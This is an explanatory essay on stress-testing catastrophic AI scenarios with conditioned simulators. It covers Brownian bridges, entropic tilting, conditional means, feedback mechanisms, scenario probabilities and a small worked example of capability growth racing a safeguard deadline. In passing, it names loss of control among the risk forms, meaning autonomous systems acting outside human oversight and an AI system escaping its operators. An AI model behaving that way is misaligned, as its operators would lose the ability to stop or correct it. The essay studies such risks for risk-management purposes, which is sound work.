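# Stress-testing catastrophic AI scenarios with simulators conditioned on expert-specified futures

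## What stress tests and scenario generators do

In a stress test, a risk manager works out what a bank, a portfolio or a whole financial system would lose in a specified bad future. A scenario generator is a computer model that produces many possible futures, good and bad. Each run produces one path for share prices, interest rates, unemployment or another variable the user chooses, and users run the model several thousand times to see the range of what might happen. Banks, insurers and their supervisors rely on both tools, and researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI have started to borrow from them.

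A simulator fitted to past AI progress mostly reproduces the past, which contains no AI catastrophe. Experts can describe futures outside that record, and a modeller can build simulated paths around their descriptions. Those paths might show dangers that the fitted simulator leaves out. They might also understate the danger in a new way, for instance if every path stays close to the few futures the experts happened to think of.

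Catastrophic AI risk here means the risk of very large-scale harm from AI, which takes three main forms. In large-scale misuse, people use AI to do damage they otherwise couldn't, such as building a biological or cyber weapon. In a loss of control, autonomous systems act outside human oversight in ways their operators did not intend and cannot easily stop. In a systemic failure, AI destabilises economic, political or information systems that many people depend on, possibly without any attacker or any single system at fault. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) names all three and adds surveillance or control of populations by states or companies. The forms overlap in practice. A collapse of the power grid, one of the paper's examples, could start with a saboteur, an AI system acting on its own, or many automated systems reacting to one another.

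### How a scenario generator works

*On complex economic scenario generators* defines an actuarial scenario generator as a framework for simulating the joint behaviour of financial markets and the economy. Simulating them jointly matters because a generator that drew each variable separately would miss the coincidences that do the most damage. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives the example of three storms that met off the coast of Maine and were far more destructive together than they would have been one after another.

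In *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)*, Asadi and Li (2026) write the generator as a function with two inputs, $Y = G(Z, c)$. The context $c$ describes the present state of the world, $Z$ is a random draw, and the output $Y$ is a path, stored as a table with a row for each variable and a column for each date. Drawing $Z$ again with $c$ fixed gives another path from the same starting point. The user converts each path into an outcome, such as the loss on a portfolio, and summarises the outcomes with a measure of risk. A generator for AI might track the computing power that companies use for training, the share of AI research that AI systems carry out, and the number of serious incidents.

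Modelers have to choose values for average growth, the size of a typical shock, and how strongly shocks coincide. They usually do this by historical calibration, which means setting the values so that the simulated paths resemble past data. Suppose that an index of AI capability rose by between 20 and 40 percent in each of the last ten years. A generator calibrated to that decade will produce mostly years in the same range, a few outside it, and practically never a year in which the index rises tenfold. Suppose also that AI systems speed up AI research sharply once they can do most of it unaided, and that they have not yet reached that point. The data then contain no trace of this effect, so even careful calibration cannot recover it.

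Calibration can understate extremes even when the historical record contains them. Asadi and Li point out that modellers typically train generators to match historical paths overall, which can give too little weight to rare events. A generator can therefore match history closely overall and still give a badly wrong estimate of risk. Improving the fit doesn't necessarily help. Kwakkel, Auping and van den End (2026), in *Identifying scenarios of interest under deep uncertainty*, ran several versions of a model of the euro area economy and found that the larger, better-fitting ones tended to produce less dispersed outcomes. They call the resulting mistake the "fallacy of statistical fit", in which a user picks the model that best explains the past, though it may also be the one that produces the fewest extreme outcomes.

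### Measuring the tail

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every range of possible outcomes. Its tail is the far end, where outcomes are much worse than typical and each is unlikely. Tail risk covers both how likely those outcomes are and how severe they would be.

Finance has two standard summaries of it. Value-at-risk at the 95 percent level is the smallest loss $\ell$ for which the probability of losing $\ell$ or less is at least 95 percent. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. (Asadi and Li define both in terms of gains, so that their bad outcomes sit at the lower end of the distribution; the idea is the same.)

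A generator might produce 100 equally likely paths for a bank's results next year. The largest loss across 95 of these paths is 10 million euros. The table shows the two measures under different assumptions about the other five paths.

| Five worst losses (million euros) | 95% value-at-risk | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 15, 20, 40, 113 | 10 | 40 |
| 12, 15, 20, 40, 513 | 10 | 120 |
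| 12, 13, 15, 20, 40 | 10 | 20 |

Value-at-risk does not change, because it measures where the tail begins and not how far it extends. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, says expected shortfall makes up for this shortcoming, and its market-risk rules have shifted to that measure. But expected shortfall is only as good as the paths used to calculate it. In the bottom row, the generator lacks the mechanism that caused the loss of 113 million, so it produces an ordinary bad year with a loss of 13 million instead. Expected shortfall halves, and the output does not show the user that the mechanism is missing.

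A single number is also an incomplete description of risk. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of risk analysis, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argue that risk is a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage. Averaging that curve would treat a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever probability times damage was the same for both. They add that, because analysts are unsure of the curve itself, a full account of risk requires a family of curves.

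### Stress tests and their scenarios

A stress test usually starts from a scenario and works forward to a loss. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026) defines an adverse scenario as a set of economic and financial conditions significantly worse than the baseline, designed to strain a bank, a portfolio or a financial system. Scenarios should be "sufficiently severe but plausible". A harsher scenario is generally harder to believe, and the definition attaches no probability to "severe" or "plausible", so much depends on the judgement of whoever writes the scenario. The Committee also allows scenarios with no basis in historical events, including where the historical data contain no severe crisis, as is the case for AI catastrophes.

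The result of a stress test is often a scenario table. Cai, Haugh and Li (2026), in *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk*, describe a line in such a table where the S&P 500 share index falls by 3 percent, the volatility implied by option prices rises by several points, and the portfolio gains or loses a stated sum. In the standard calculation, the risk manager shocks a few variables and holds the rest constant. Users tend to read the answer as the expected result if the scenario occurs. Cai and colleagues argue that this is frequently wrong, because a shock in one part of the market changes how the rest is likely to behave. They would report a range for each scenario to show the within-scenario spread, which is how much outcomes still differ once the scenario has happened.

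Scenarios come from four usual sources, in a classification that Cai and colleagues take from the European Central Bank (ECB):

- **Replayed history.** The analyst applies the market moves of a past crisis to today's portfolio. Nobody can call the moves impossible, but the test covers only what has already happened.
- **Hypothetical narrative.** Experts write a story about the future and attach numbers to it. The story can include things without precedent, though it often arrives with no statement of how likely it is.
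- **Draws from a fitted model.** A generator calibrated to historical data supplies the paths along with their probabilities, and carries over the limits of the data.
- **Reverse search.** The analyst fixes a level of loss and looks for scenarios likely to exceed it.

Cai and colleagues note that the categories overlap. A conditioned simulator combines a narrative with a model. Experts set anchors, which are values for chosen variables at given dates, and the modeller then forces or reweights the generator's paths to match them.

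Reverse stress tests are based on reverse search. In ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), supervisors gave 110 banks the same outcome, a fall of three percentage points in the ratio of a bank's core capital to its risk-weighted assets. Each bank had to construct a geopolitical scenario that would cause this fall. The supervisors wanted the scenario most relevant to each bank, which was not necessarily the most likely.

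A reverse search is attractive for AI risk because the analyst can start with the catastrophe and need not guess in advance which development will lead to it. But Kwakkel and colleagues point out that such a search works through a specified set of shocks and assumes the analyst already knows the relevant risk factors, how they interact and how far each can move. It will not find a route to failure that depends on variables missing from the model. They propose instead to sample a very large number of combinations of these factors without assigning probabilities to them, run each through a model, and trace the worrying outcomes back to the combinations that produced them. This relaxes the assumptions about which combinations matter, but someone still has to choose the variables and their ranges.

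### Severity, likelihood and completeness

Kaplan and Garrick reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. They write the answer as a set of triplets $(s_i, p_i, x_i)$, where $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage. Discussions of stress tests often conflate these three questions.

Severity is the damage a scenario would cause if it happened. Carpenter and colleagues describe a US government exercise on terrorism insurance in which insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. No such attack has taken place. Insurers mainly had to report total losses, which they could estimate perfectly without any view on whether the attack will occur.

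Judging how likely a scenario is requires evidence from outside the scenario. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a five-year global recession. The Bank chose its severity to represent a tail-risk outcome and states explicitly that the scenario is not a forecast. Making a scenario harsher or more detailed does not make it more probable, although added detail can make it seem more likely.

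Completeness means that the list includes the scenarios that matter. In the small banking example above, the bottom row of the table omits the worst path, so neither its severity nor its likelihood is considered. Kaplan and Garrick took this problem from critics of an American study of nuclear reactor safety, who said they worried less about the accidents in the study than about those its analysts had not imagined. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other", containing every scenario not on the list, and estimating its probability. They concede that this looks like a logical trick, but it makes the analyst put a number on the omitted scenarios, which implicitly have a probability of zero when the listed ones already add up to 100 percent.

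Carpenter and colleagues draw a related distinction between catastrophic events that have been observed, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Expert scenarios move events out of the unimagined group. Historical calibration uses only the observed group, which can lead to the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. Following the writer Nassim Taleb, they call this the Lucretius problem. The strongest reason to add expert scenarios to a simulator is therefore that they cover events it might otherwise miss. The experts' estimates of how likely those events are may be little better than the simulator's.

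### What is different about an AI catastrophe

Kaplan and Garrick observe that we always have some evidence about the "other" category, because we know that none of its scenarios has happened yet. For AI that evidence is weak, because the record is too short to rule out even annual risks that no bank supervisor would tolerate. If a catastrophe had a constant 2 percent chance of occurring each year, there would still be about an 82 percent chance of ten years without one. At 5 percent a year, that chance would be about 60 percent.

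There is also no past AI catastrophe to measure. For events that have never occurred, Paté-Cornell advises breaking them into a chain of steps and multiplying the probability of the first step by the probability of each later step given the one before it. This works best when there are historical data for some of the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies heavily on the historical frequency of events to estimate the risk without AI, then estimates how much AI adds. The paper acknowledges that loss of control has no such baseline, so the method's estimates are better supported for an AI-assisted cyberattack than for an AI system that escapes its operators.

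The mechanisms may also change. Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI with drug regulation, where doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and mainly need to estimate how often a new medicine will cause it. With AI, both the kinds of harm and the routes to them are partly unknown, and the distribution of losses may shift as systems become more capable. More years of data would help less than usual if the data came from systems unlike the ones that matter.

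Measuring the loss is also hard. The ECB could give 110 banks the same target because they all calculate their capital ratios under common rules. Deaths, economic damage and a loss of political control can't be added into one figure. For such cases, Kaplan and Garrick suggest treating damage as having several dimensions, so that the risk curve becomes a surface. A modeller running a reverse stress test on AI must first decide what counts as failure, and reasonable people could choose differently.

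Work on these problems is at an early stage. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), researchers often write scenarios and estimate risks separately, and a conditioned simulator would combine the two. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), which proposes a framework for simulation-based testing, treats every result as conditional on the scenario generator that produced it. Where calibration is weak, it reads the results as bounds under stated assumptions and makes no claim about how often the events would occur in the real world. Under that rule, a 3 percent chance of catastrophe in a weakly calibrated simulator of AI progress would mainly describe how the simulator behaves under its assumptions.

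## How conditioning a simulator changes its tail

A modeller can impose the same scenario on a simulator in several ways, and the choice of method can affect the tail more than the scenario does. Suppose experts expect an index of damage to reach a given level in five years. The modeller can force every path through that level or give extra weight to paths that end near it. The modeller can also set one variable by hand and let the rest respond as they usually have, or rewrite the simulator to include whatever would push the index that high. These methods come from finance and economics. The mathematics applies to AI unchanged, because it depends only on the simulator and the constraint, but the inputs would be much less reliable.

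Most of the examples below measure distance in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 1 outcome in 6 is more than one standard deviation above the average, 1 in 44 is more than two above, and 1 in 740 is more than three above.

### Forcing paths through an anchor

The simplest random path is Brownian motion. Its movements in separate periods are independent and follow a normal distribution, so uncertainty builds up over time. After a time $u$ the standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{u}$, where $\sigma$ is the volatility. To make such a path arrive at an anchor on a fixed date $T$, modellers use a Brownian bridge. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *FORESIGHT-9*, use one to generate artificial markets for testing AI trading agents:

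$$x_u = a + (b-a)\frac{u}{T} + \sigma\left(B_u - \frac{u\,B_T}{T}\right)$$

Here $x_u$ is the logarithm of a price at time $u$, $a$ is its starting value, $b$ is the anchor and $B$ is a Brownian path. The terms in $a$ and $b$ form a straight line from start to anchor. The last bracket adds noise around that line and equals zero at both ends.

The variance of $B_u$ is $u$, the variance of $B_T$ is $T$, and their covariance is $u$. The last bracket therefore has variance $u - 2u^2/T + u^2/T = u(1 - u/T)$. The bridge's standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 - u/T}$ times that of a free path. This is 87 percent of the free path's a quarter of the way along, 71 percent at the midpoint, 32 percent with a tenth of the time left, and zero at the anchor. No simulated path can be worse than the anchor on that date. If the experts wrote down a damage index of 100, the simulated chance of 101 on that day is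 zero, however many paths are run.

Anchored paths can still overshoot before the anchor date, but they do so much less often. If paths start at 0 and the unit is the standard deviation of a free path at time $T$, a bridge anchored at 1 has a 1.8 percent chance of touching 2 along the way, compared with 23 percent for a free path with the same average trend. The anchor cuts the risk of a temporary disaster by a factor of more than ten, although the experts expressed no opinion about the intervening period.

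Adding anchors reduces the spread of simulated paths. Luo and colleagues describe nine crises running from July 2026 to the end of 2035, each with four or five stages and new anchors at the end of every stage. With five stages of equal length, the standard deviation would never exceed about 22 percent of what a path without anchors would reach by the end. Luo and colleagues also take the volatility from 2020 to 2026, so a nuclear escalation and a pandemic get the same day-to-day noise as the recent past. This design is reasonable for a benchmark, where every agent has to face the same market, but it would be a poor way to estimate a tail, and they state that their futures are not draws from a calibrated probability law.

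Pinning also removes the base simulator's growth rate from the result. The formula has no growth-rate term, so two simulators with the same volatility but different growth rates will produce identical pinned paths.

A partial remedy is to ask the experts for a range and draw a new anchor from it for each path. If the anchor has variance $v$, the variance at time $u$ becomes $\sigma^2 u(1-u/T) + (u/T)^2 v$. At the anchor date this equals $v$, so the simulated uncertainty matches the experts'. If they choose $v = \sigma^2 T$, the paths have the same spread as the free path. If they give a narrow range, the tail will be thin, and the simulator will not correct it.

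### Reweighting the paths

Entropic tilting changes the probabilities of the paths but not the paths themselves. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 2005 paper by Robertson and co-authors. Portfolio managers know it as entropy pooling, the name Meucci (2010) uses in *Fully Flexible Views*. It is practical for them because they can keep the portfolio values they have already calculated for each path and recalculate only the probabilities.

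Suppose a simulator has produced $n$ paths. Path $i$ has probability $p_i$, usually $1/n$, and a value $s_i$ for the variable in the scenario. Experts think the average of this variable should be $m$. Many sets of new probabilities $f_i$ would achieve that. Tilting picks the set closest to the original, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The problem is to minimise

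$$\sum_i f_i \log\frac{f_i}{p_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i f_i s_i = m, \quad \sum_i f_i = 1.$$

Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, solve it with Lagrange multipliers, which attach a penalty to breaking each constraint. Let $\tau$ be the multiplier for the average and $\kappa$ the one for the total. Setting the derivative with respect to each $f_i$ to zero gives

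$$\log\frac{f_i}{p_i} + 1 - \tau s_i - \kappa = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad f_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{\tau s_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\tau s_j}}.$$

The modeller then adjusts $\tau$ until the average equals $m$. For example, five equally likely paths might lose between 0 and 4 million euros, with an average loss of 2 million, while an expert thinks the average should be 3 million.

| Loss (million euros) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
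|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After tilting | 5% | 8% | 15% | 26% | 46% |

Each extra million of loss multiplies a path's weight by about 1.76. If the expert had asked for an average loss of 5 million, no value of $\tau$ would work, because no path loses more than 4 million. Conditioning multiplies each path's old probability by a factor, so a path that the base simulator never produces still has probability zero.

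A smooth distribution such as the normal has no largest value, so in theory it avoids this problem. Tallman and West show that when a modeller tilts a normal distribution to a new average, it stays normal and keeps all its variances and correlations. The spread within the scenario therefore survives, which is an improvement on the bridge, but the tail shifts without changing shape. In practice, the modeller also has a finite number of paths, and few of them lie anywhere near the new average.

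Effective sample size measures how few. It is $1/\sum_i f_i^2$, which equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single path has all the weight. For a standard normal base and a shift of $d$ standard deviations, the weights are proportional to $e^{dy}$. In a large sample, the effective share of the paths is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight:

$$\frac{\left(E[e^{dy}]\right)^2}{E[e^{2dy}]} = \frac{e^{d^2}}{e^{2d^2}} = e^{-d^2}$$

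| Shift (standard deviations) | Effective share | What 10,000 paths are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 3,679 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 183 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 1.2 |

At a shift of 3, half of the new distribution should lie above 3, but only about 13 or 14 of the original 10,000 paths do. Those few paths have to represent half of the scenario's probability. A single run will usually give a better figure than 1.2, but this is misleading because the formula accounts for very extreme draws that would dominate the weighted average, and a run of 10,000 paths normally doesn't contain them.

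Conditioning a simulator on even modest changes can substantially reduce its effective sample size. In a simulated example, Tallman and West raised the quartiles of the total of two related quantities by 5, 15 and 20 percent, and the effective sample size fell to about 70 percent of the original. Raising them by 15, 25 and 50 percent reduced it to about 17 percent.

That example constrains percentiles, whereas the earlier ones constrained an average. With percentiles, every path between two stated values gets the same multiplier, which is the new probability of that interval divided by the old one. Suppose the base simulator gives a 1 percent chance of exceeding some level of damage and experts put it at 10 percent. Each path beyond that level becomes ten times as likely, but the relative probabilities of bad and far worse outcomes beyond it don't change. With 10,000 paths, the effective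 sample size is 5,500, which looks adequate, but the tail still consists of the same 100 paths.

#### When the base already has a fat tail

Tilting fails in a different way for fat-tailed distributions, which seem like the natural choice for catastrophic risk because they make extreme outcomes much more common than the normal distribution does. *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures* (Dey and Juneja, 2012) shows that tilting cannot raise the average of a Pareto distribution, whose density falls as a power of the loss $s$, to a higher finite value. The factor $e^{\tau s}$ grows faster than any power can shrink, so any positive $\tau$ makes the average infinite.

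The modeller can get a near-solution by cutting the distribution off at some very large loss $M$, so that suitable weights exist, but this hardly helps. Dey and Juneja prove that as $M$ grows, both $\tau$ and the divergence from the base fall towards zero. This happens because a tiny probability on an extremely large loss is enough to raise the average while the rest of the distribution hardly moves. The experts probably meant something else by "losses will be higher than you think". A finite set of simulated paths always has a largest loss, so software will usually find weights without warning that they depend on how large that loss happened to be.

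There are two ways to fix this. Dey and Juneja replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence with one that makes the weights grow as a power of the loss, but this can raise the average only up to a limit. For a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1, the limit for the simplest version is a factor of about 2.7. The modeller can instead constrain percentiles, which always has a solution if the base distribution gives some probability to each interval between them. It is therefore safer to ask experts for the chance of exceeding a level than for an average.

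Whichever version the modeller uses, the new probabilities are not evidence that the scenario is right. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) points out that an imposed value comes from outside the formal probability model, and treats tilting as a decision about what to assume, not an inference. Meucci shows that if the user puts full probability on one exact value, the result is the same as ordinary conditioning. The formula is then the same as if the user had observed that value, even though they have only assumed it.

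### Letting the other variables follow

A stress test often fixes one variable and needs values for all the others. In 1998 Paul Kupiec proposed moving them to their expected values given the shock, where the usual practice was to hold them still. For two normal variables with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, a shock that sets the first variable to $s$ gives the second

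$$\text{mean} = \mu_2 + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}(s-\mu_1), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sigma_2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

*Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (Sparviero and Viola, 2025) gives the version for any number of assets, which produces a coherent joint scenario. But the other variables respond in strict proportion to the shock, and their remaining spread is exactly the same after a shock of ten standard deviations as after a shock of one.

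The result then depends on the correlation between variables. Suppose one variable jumps by five standard deviations, and the analyst wants the probability that a second rises by more than four. With a historical correlation of 0.3, the second variable rises by 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the probability is about 0.4 percent. If the correlation rises to 0.9 in the crisis, the same shock raises the second variable by 4.5 on average, and the probability is about 87 percent. For AI, the relevant correlation might be between failures at different companies. Data from a period when few companies relied on the same system would be a poor guide to that correlation in a period when most of them do.

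Sparviero and Viola allow analysts to estimate correlations from periods of distress. They also offer a method that doesn't assume a normal distribution. It collects the past days on which the shocked asset moved by about the required amount and averages what the other assets did. No such days exist if the shock is larger than any on record. Their main set-up partly avoids this problem by converting a long shock into equal daily steps. A 30 percent fall over 60 trading days becomes a fall of about 0.6 percent a day, which has happened many times. The estimated dependence between assets then comes from mildly bad days, and the analyst has to assume that a crash is a long run of them. Sparviero and Viola note that weekly or monthly steps would also work.

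More flexible models don't have to assume a straight-line response. Molavipour, Javid and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Neural SDEs for Financial Time-Series Generation*, object that under a normal model, a rise and a fall of 0.05 percentage points in one interest rate have equal and opposite effects on another, whatever the state of the market. They train neural networks to learn how the response varies with recent conditions. The networks are trained on windows of historical data, so they can learn a change of regime only if the data contain something like it.

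#### The plausible worst case

A related method searches for the most damaging combination of shocks instead of the most likely one. Breuer and co-authors (2009) limit how implausible a scenario may be, then look for the largest loss within that limit. They measure implausibility by Mahalanobis distance, which is the number of standard deviations from the average after allowing for correlations.

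Take two variables with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.3, and a loss equal to their sum. Shocking one by 3 and setting the other to its conditional mean gives a loss of $3 + 0.9 = 3.9$, at a Mahalanobis distance of exactly 3. The worst combination at that distance moves each variable by about 2.4 and gives a loss of $3\sqrt{2 + 2(0.3)} = 4.8$. The conditional-mean scenario is therefore no more plausible, by this measure, than one with a loss nearly a quarter larger.

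The search can expose a vulnerability that nobody thought to test, but past correlations still determine the shape of the region it searches. With a correlation of 0.9, the worst loss in the same example would be 5.8. The probability of an outcome falling within the distance limit also depends on the number of variables. In a normal model, 99 percent of outcomes lie within a distance of 3 with two variables, but only 47 percent do with ten. Adding variables while keeping the same limit therefore makes the test milder.

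### Giving the scenario its own mechanism

All the methods so far start from a simulator whose workings stay fixed. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, define a scenario more broadly, as a distribution that depends on both assumptions and a model:

$$p_j(y) = p(y \mid A_j, M_j)$$

$A_j$ stands for the conditions in scenario $j$, such as high oil prices or weak demand abroad, and $M_j$ for the model that turns those conditions into outcomes. The baseline model can simulate a mild slowdown abroad, but a banking crisis may need a different model that includes forced asset sales and bank runs.

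For example, suppose that shocks follow a standard normal distribution and that the loss in the baseline simulator equals the shock. A loss above 7 then has a probability of less than one in a hundred billion. Now suppose that once losses pass 2, each further euro of loss forces investors to sell, which causes another 80 cents of loss, then another 64 cents, and so on. With this feedback, each euro of shock beyond 2 causes $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ euros of loss. A shock of 3 now produces a loss of $2 + 5 = 7$, so the chance of a loss above 7 rises to about one in 740, even though the distribution of shocks is the same.

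Reweighting could not have found this result, because the largest of 10,000 baseline losses would typically be about 4, leaving no path near 7 to give weight to. Imposing a bigger shock would produce a loss that large. Adrian and colleagues observe that a large enough shock can cause a deep recession even in a linear model, but that it may force inflation, interest rates and other variables into implausible combinations. They also warn that tilting a baseline to match a crisis scenario may miss the fat tails that the crisis mechanism would produce.

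The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the mechanism and its strength. If each euro of loss caused another 90 cents, the same shock of 3 would produce a loss of 12. At 100 cents or more, the losses would have no limit. An economist can at least study past banking crises to judge which figure is reasonable. AI systems that speed up AI research would create the same general kind of feedback, but there is no completed episode to study. A simulator with its own AI mechanism can show what follows from a given strength of feedback, but uncertainty about that strength makes the tail uncertain too.

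### From scenarios to a probability

None of this yet gives the chance of a catastrophe. A stress test estimates the loss if the scenario happens, or at best the chance of a large loss if it happens. The law of total probability shows what else the analyst needs. If $L$ is the loss and $x$ a threshold,

$$P(L > x) = \sum_j P(L > x \mid A_j)\,P(A_j).$$

The sum is valid when exactly one of the scenarios $A_j$ must occur. Here is an invented example for a bank, with a threshold of 50 million euros:

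| Scenario | Probability | Chance of losing over 50 million | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Recession without a credit crisis | 8% | 2% | 0.16% |
| Credit crisis | 2% | 40% | 0.80% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.05% |

The crisis accounts for about three quarters of the total. If its probability were 5 percent instead of 2, with ordinary years correspondingly less likely, the total would be about 2.2 percent. The 40 percent figure for the crisis came from the simulator, but improving the simulator would not settle which probability to assign to the crisis itself.

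A bare stress test gives only the 40 percent, which is compatible with any overall probability from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. Adding the scenario's own probability gives a lower bound on the overall risk. If a credit crisis has a 2 percent chance, the overall risk is at least 0.8 percent (40 percent of 2 percent). It could still be as high as 98.8 percent, because the remaining scenarios could be disastrous too. A lower bound requires only one well-studied scenario with a defensible probability, so it may be useful for AI, where a complete list of scenarios is hard to imagine.

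Real sets of scenarios break the conditions in several ways:

- They overlap. If the table had listed "recession" and "credit crisis" without separating them, an analyst would have counted crises that occur during recessions twice. The Federal Reserve's scenarios for December 2007 included one for stronger domestic demand and another for the same thing plus better exports.
- They leave gaps. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category would close the list formally, but the analyst would still need a chance of catastrophe within it.
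- They are points. A continuous variable has zero probability of hitting an exact anchor, so no finite number of pinned futures can cover the possibilities. The experts have to widen "unemployment reaches 12 percent" to something like "unemployment exceeds 11 percent" before the scenario can have a probability worth stating.

The formula still applies to scenarios with different mechanisms if each scenario's definition specifies which mechanism operates and somebody can put a probability on it. Fitted scenario weights, however, are not generally probabilities. Adrian and colleagues choose weights that make the combined scenarios match a reference distribution as closely as possible. They call these weights probabilities only when the scenarios and the reference distribution all come from one model and the scenarios are exclusive and exhaustive. Otherwise, a high weight means that a scenario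 helps to reproduce the reference distribution better than the other scenarios do. If the reference distribution wrongly leaves out a danger, a scenario for that danger would get a low weight.

When a set of scenarios is incomplete, Adrian and colleagues (2025) add an artificial "backstop" scenario with a wide spread. Its lower percentile is the lowest among the existing scenarios, and its upper percentile is the highest. A large weight on the backstop indicates that the set is missing something, but not what. Because the backstop's width comes from the existing scenarios, it's a weak guide to anything far outside them.

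Meucci suggests representing a market crash as a second distribution that applies with a small probability $c$. The combined distribution can have a much fatter tail than any simple model would produce. Suppose a loss of more than four standard deviations has a probability of one in 32,000 in normal times and one in two in a crash, and the analyst sets $c$ at 2 percent. The overall probability of such a loss is then about 1 percent, and almost all of it comes from multiplying the analyst's 2 percent by one half.

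### Which methods can reveal a new tail

| Method | Source of the worst outcomes | Effect on the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge to a fixed anchor | The experts' number | Moves every path there and leaves no tail on that date |
| Bridge to a range of anchors | The experts' range | Can add a new tail, as wide as the experts make it |
| Entropic tilting | Paths the simulator already produces | Moves or enlarges an old tail |
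| Conditional means | Past correlations | Moves an old tail |
| Plausible worst case | Past correlations and a chosen limit | Finds neglected parts of an old tail |
| A new mechanism | Assumptions about how the harm arises | Can create a new tail |

The methods that can add a tail take it from expert judgement, either directly as a range or through an assumed mechanism. The advantage of a mechanism is that its consequences can surprise the people who proposed it, whereas a range of anchors reproduces exactly what the experts specified at the anchor date. For example, few people would guess that a feedback of 80 cents in the euro raises the chance of a loss from one in a hundred billion to one in 740.

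Tilting is still a sensible place to start, because it takes little compute and the effective sample size gives an early warning. Adrian and colleagues suggest that when the effective sample size is very low, the scenario conflicts with the baseline and may be better considered separately, with a direct assessment of its full distribution. But a high effective sample size doesn't show that the simulator can represent the scenario. A modeller who raises the probability of a 1 percent tail to 10 percent keeps more than half of the effective sample, even if the simulator lacks the mechanism that would make the tail catastrophic.

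## A worked stress test of a catastrophic AI scenario

A stress test for AI could follow much the same steps as one for a bank. The analyst chooses a harm and the variables that drive it, fits a base simulator to past data, and turns an expert's account of the future into anchors and mechanisms. The analyst then conditions the simulator on that scenario, computes how often the harm occurs, works backwards from the harm to find other ways it could happen, and reports the assumptions. The example below follows these steps and is small enough to check by hand. Its numbers are invented, and it is not a forecast.

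### Choosing the harm and the variables

Suppose AI systems could cause very large-scale harm once their capability has doubled eight times from today's level. Developers are building safeguards that would prevent this harm, and will have them ready in exactly two years. The harm occurs if capability reaches eight doublings before then, and is prevented otherwise.

The outcome depends on how fast capability grows, when the safeguards arrive and where the threshold lies. At first, only growth will be random.

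In reality, passing the capability threshold would not make harm certain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves, because harm also depends on who uses a system and how well its targets are defended. A fuller model would include a probability of harm once capability passes the threshold. If that probability were one in five, every chance of harm given below would be a fifth as large.

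### Fitting the base simulator

In the invented historical record, capability grows by 3 doublings a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Annual growth is normally distributed and independent from year to year. Over two years, the average is 6 doublings. The variances add up to $0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$, so the standard deviation is 0.85.

$$P(\text{harm}) = P\left(Z > \frac{8-6}{0.85}\right) = P(Z > 2.36) \approx 0.9\%$$

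Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The growth rate is close to real estimates for one measure of capability, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that an AI system completes in about half of its attempts. In an early 2026 update, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project put its current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months, or 3 and 2.7 doublings a year. The threshold of 8 is not based on estimates like these.

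Half a month's difference in doubling time sounds minor, but it changes the answer by a factor of eleven. Other reasonable changes to the fit matter too:

| Historical fit | Chance of passing 8 doublings |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.9% |
| Capability doubles every 4.5 months, not every 4 | 0.08% |
| Growth in the two years has a correlation of 0.5 | 2.7% |
| Average and spread both estimated from only six years of data | 4.8% |

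The last row uses Student's t distribution, the standard correction for a short record. The row above it concerns the assumption that a model's parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say most current AI risk models make with little justification. Checking this assumption gets harder as models grow, since ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations. The 0.9 percent figure is therefore fragile even if AI progress continues exactly as before, and an analyst should fix these problems where possible before consulting an expert.

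### Writing the scenario

The expert expects AI systems to take over much of AI research at the start of the second year, raising that year's growth from 3 doublings to 5. Capability would then have doubled 8 times after two years.

Recording only "8 doublings after two years" would lose most of this, so the scenario should also state the mechanism, when it starts, how strong it is, and what people would observe if it were happening. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends concrete triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Carpenter and colleagues want a narrative to include an earlier action that would have averted the catastrophe. In this example, developers could have kept AI systems out of research until the safeguards were ready.

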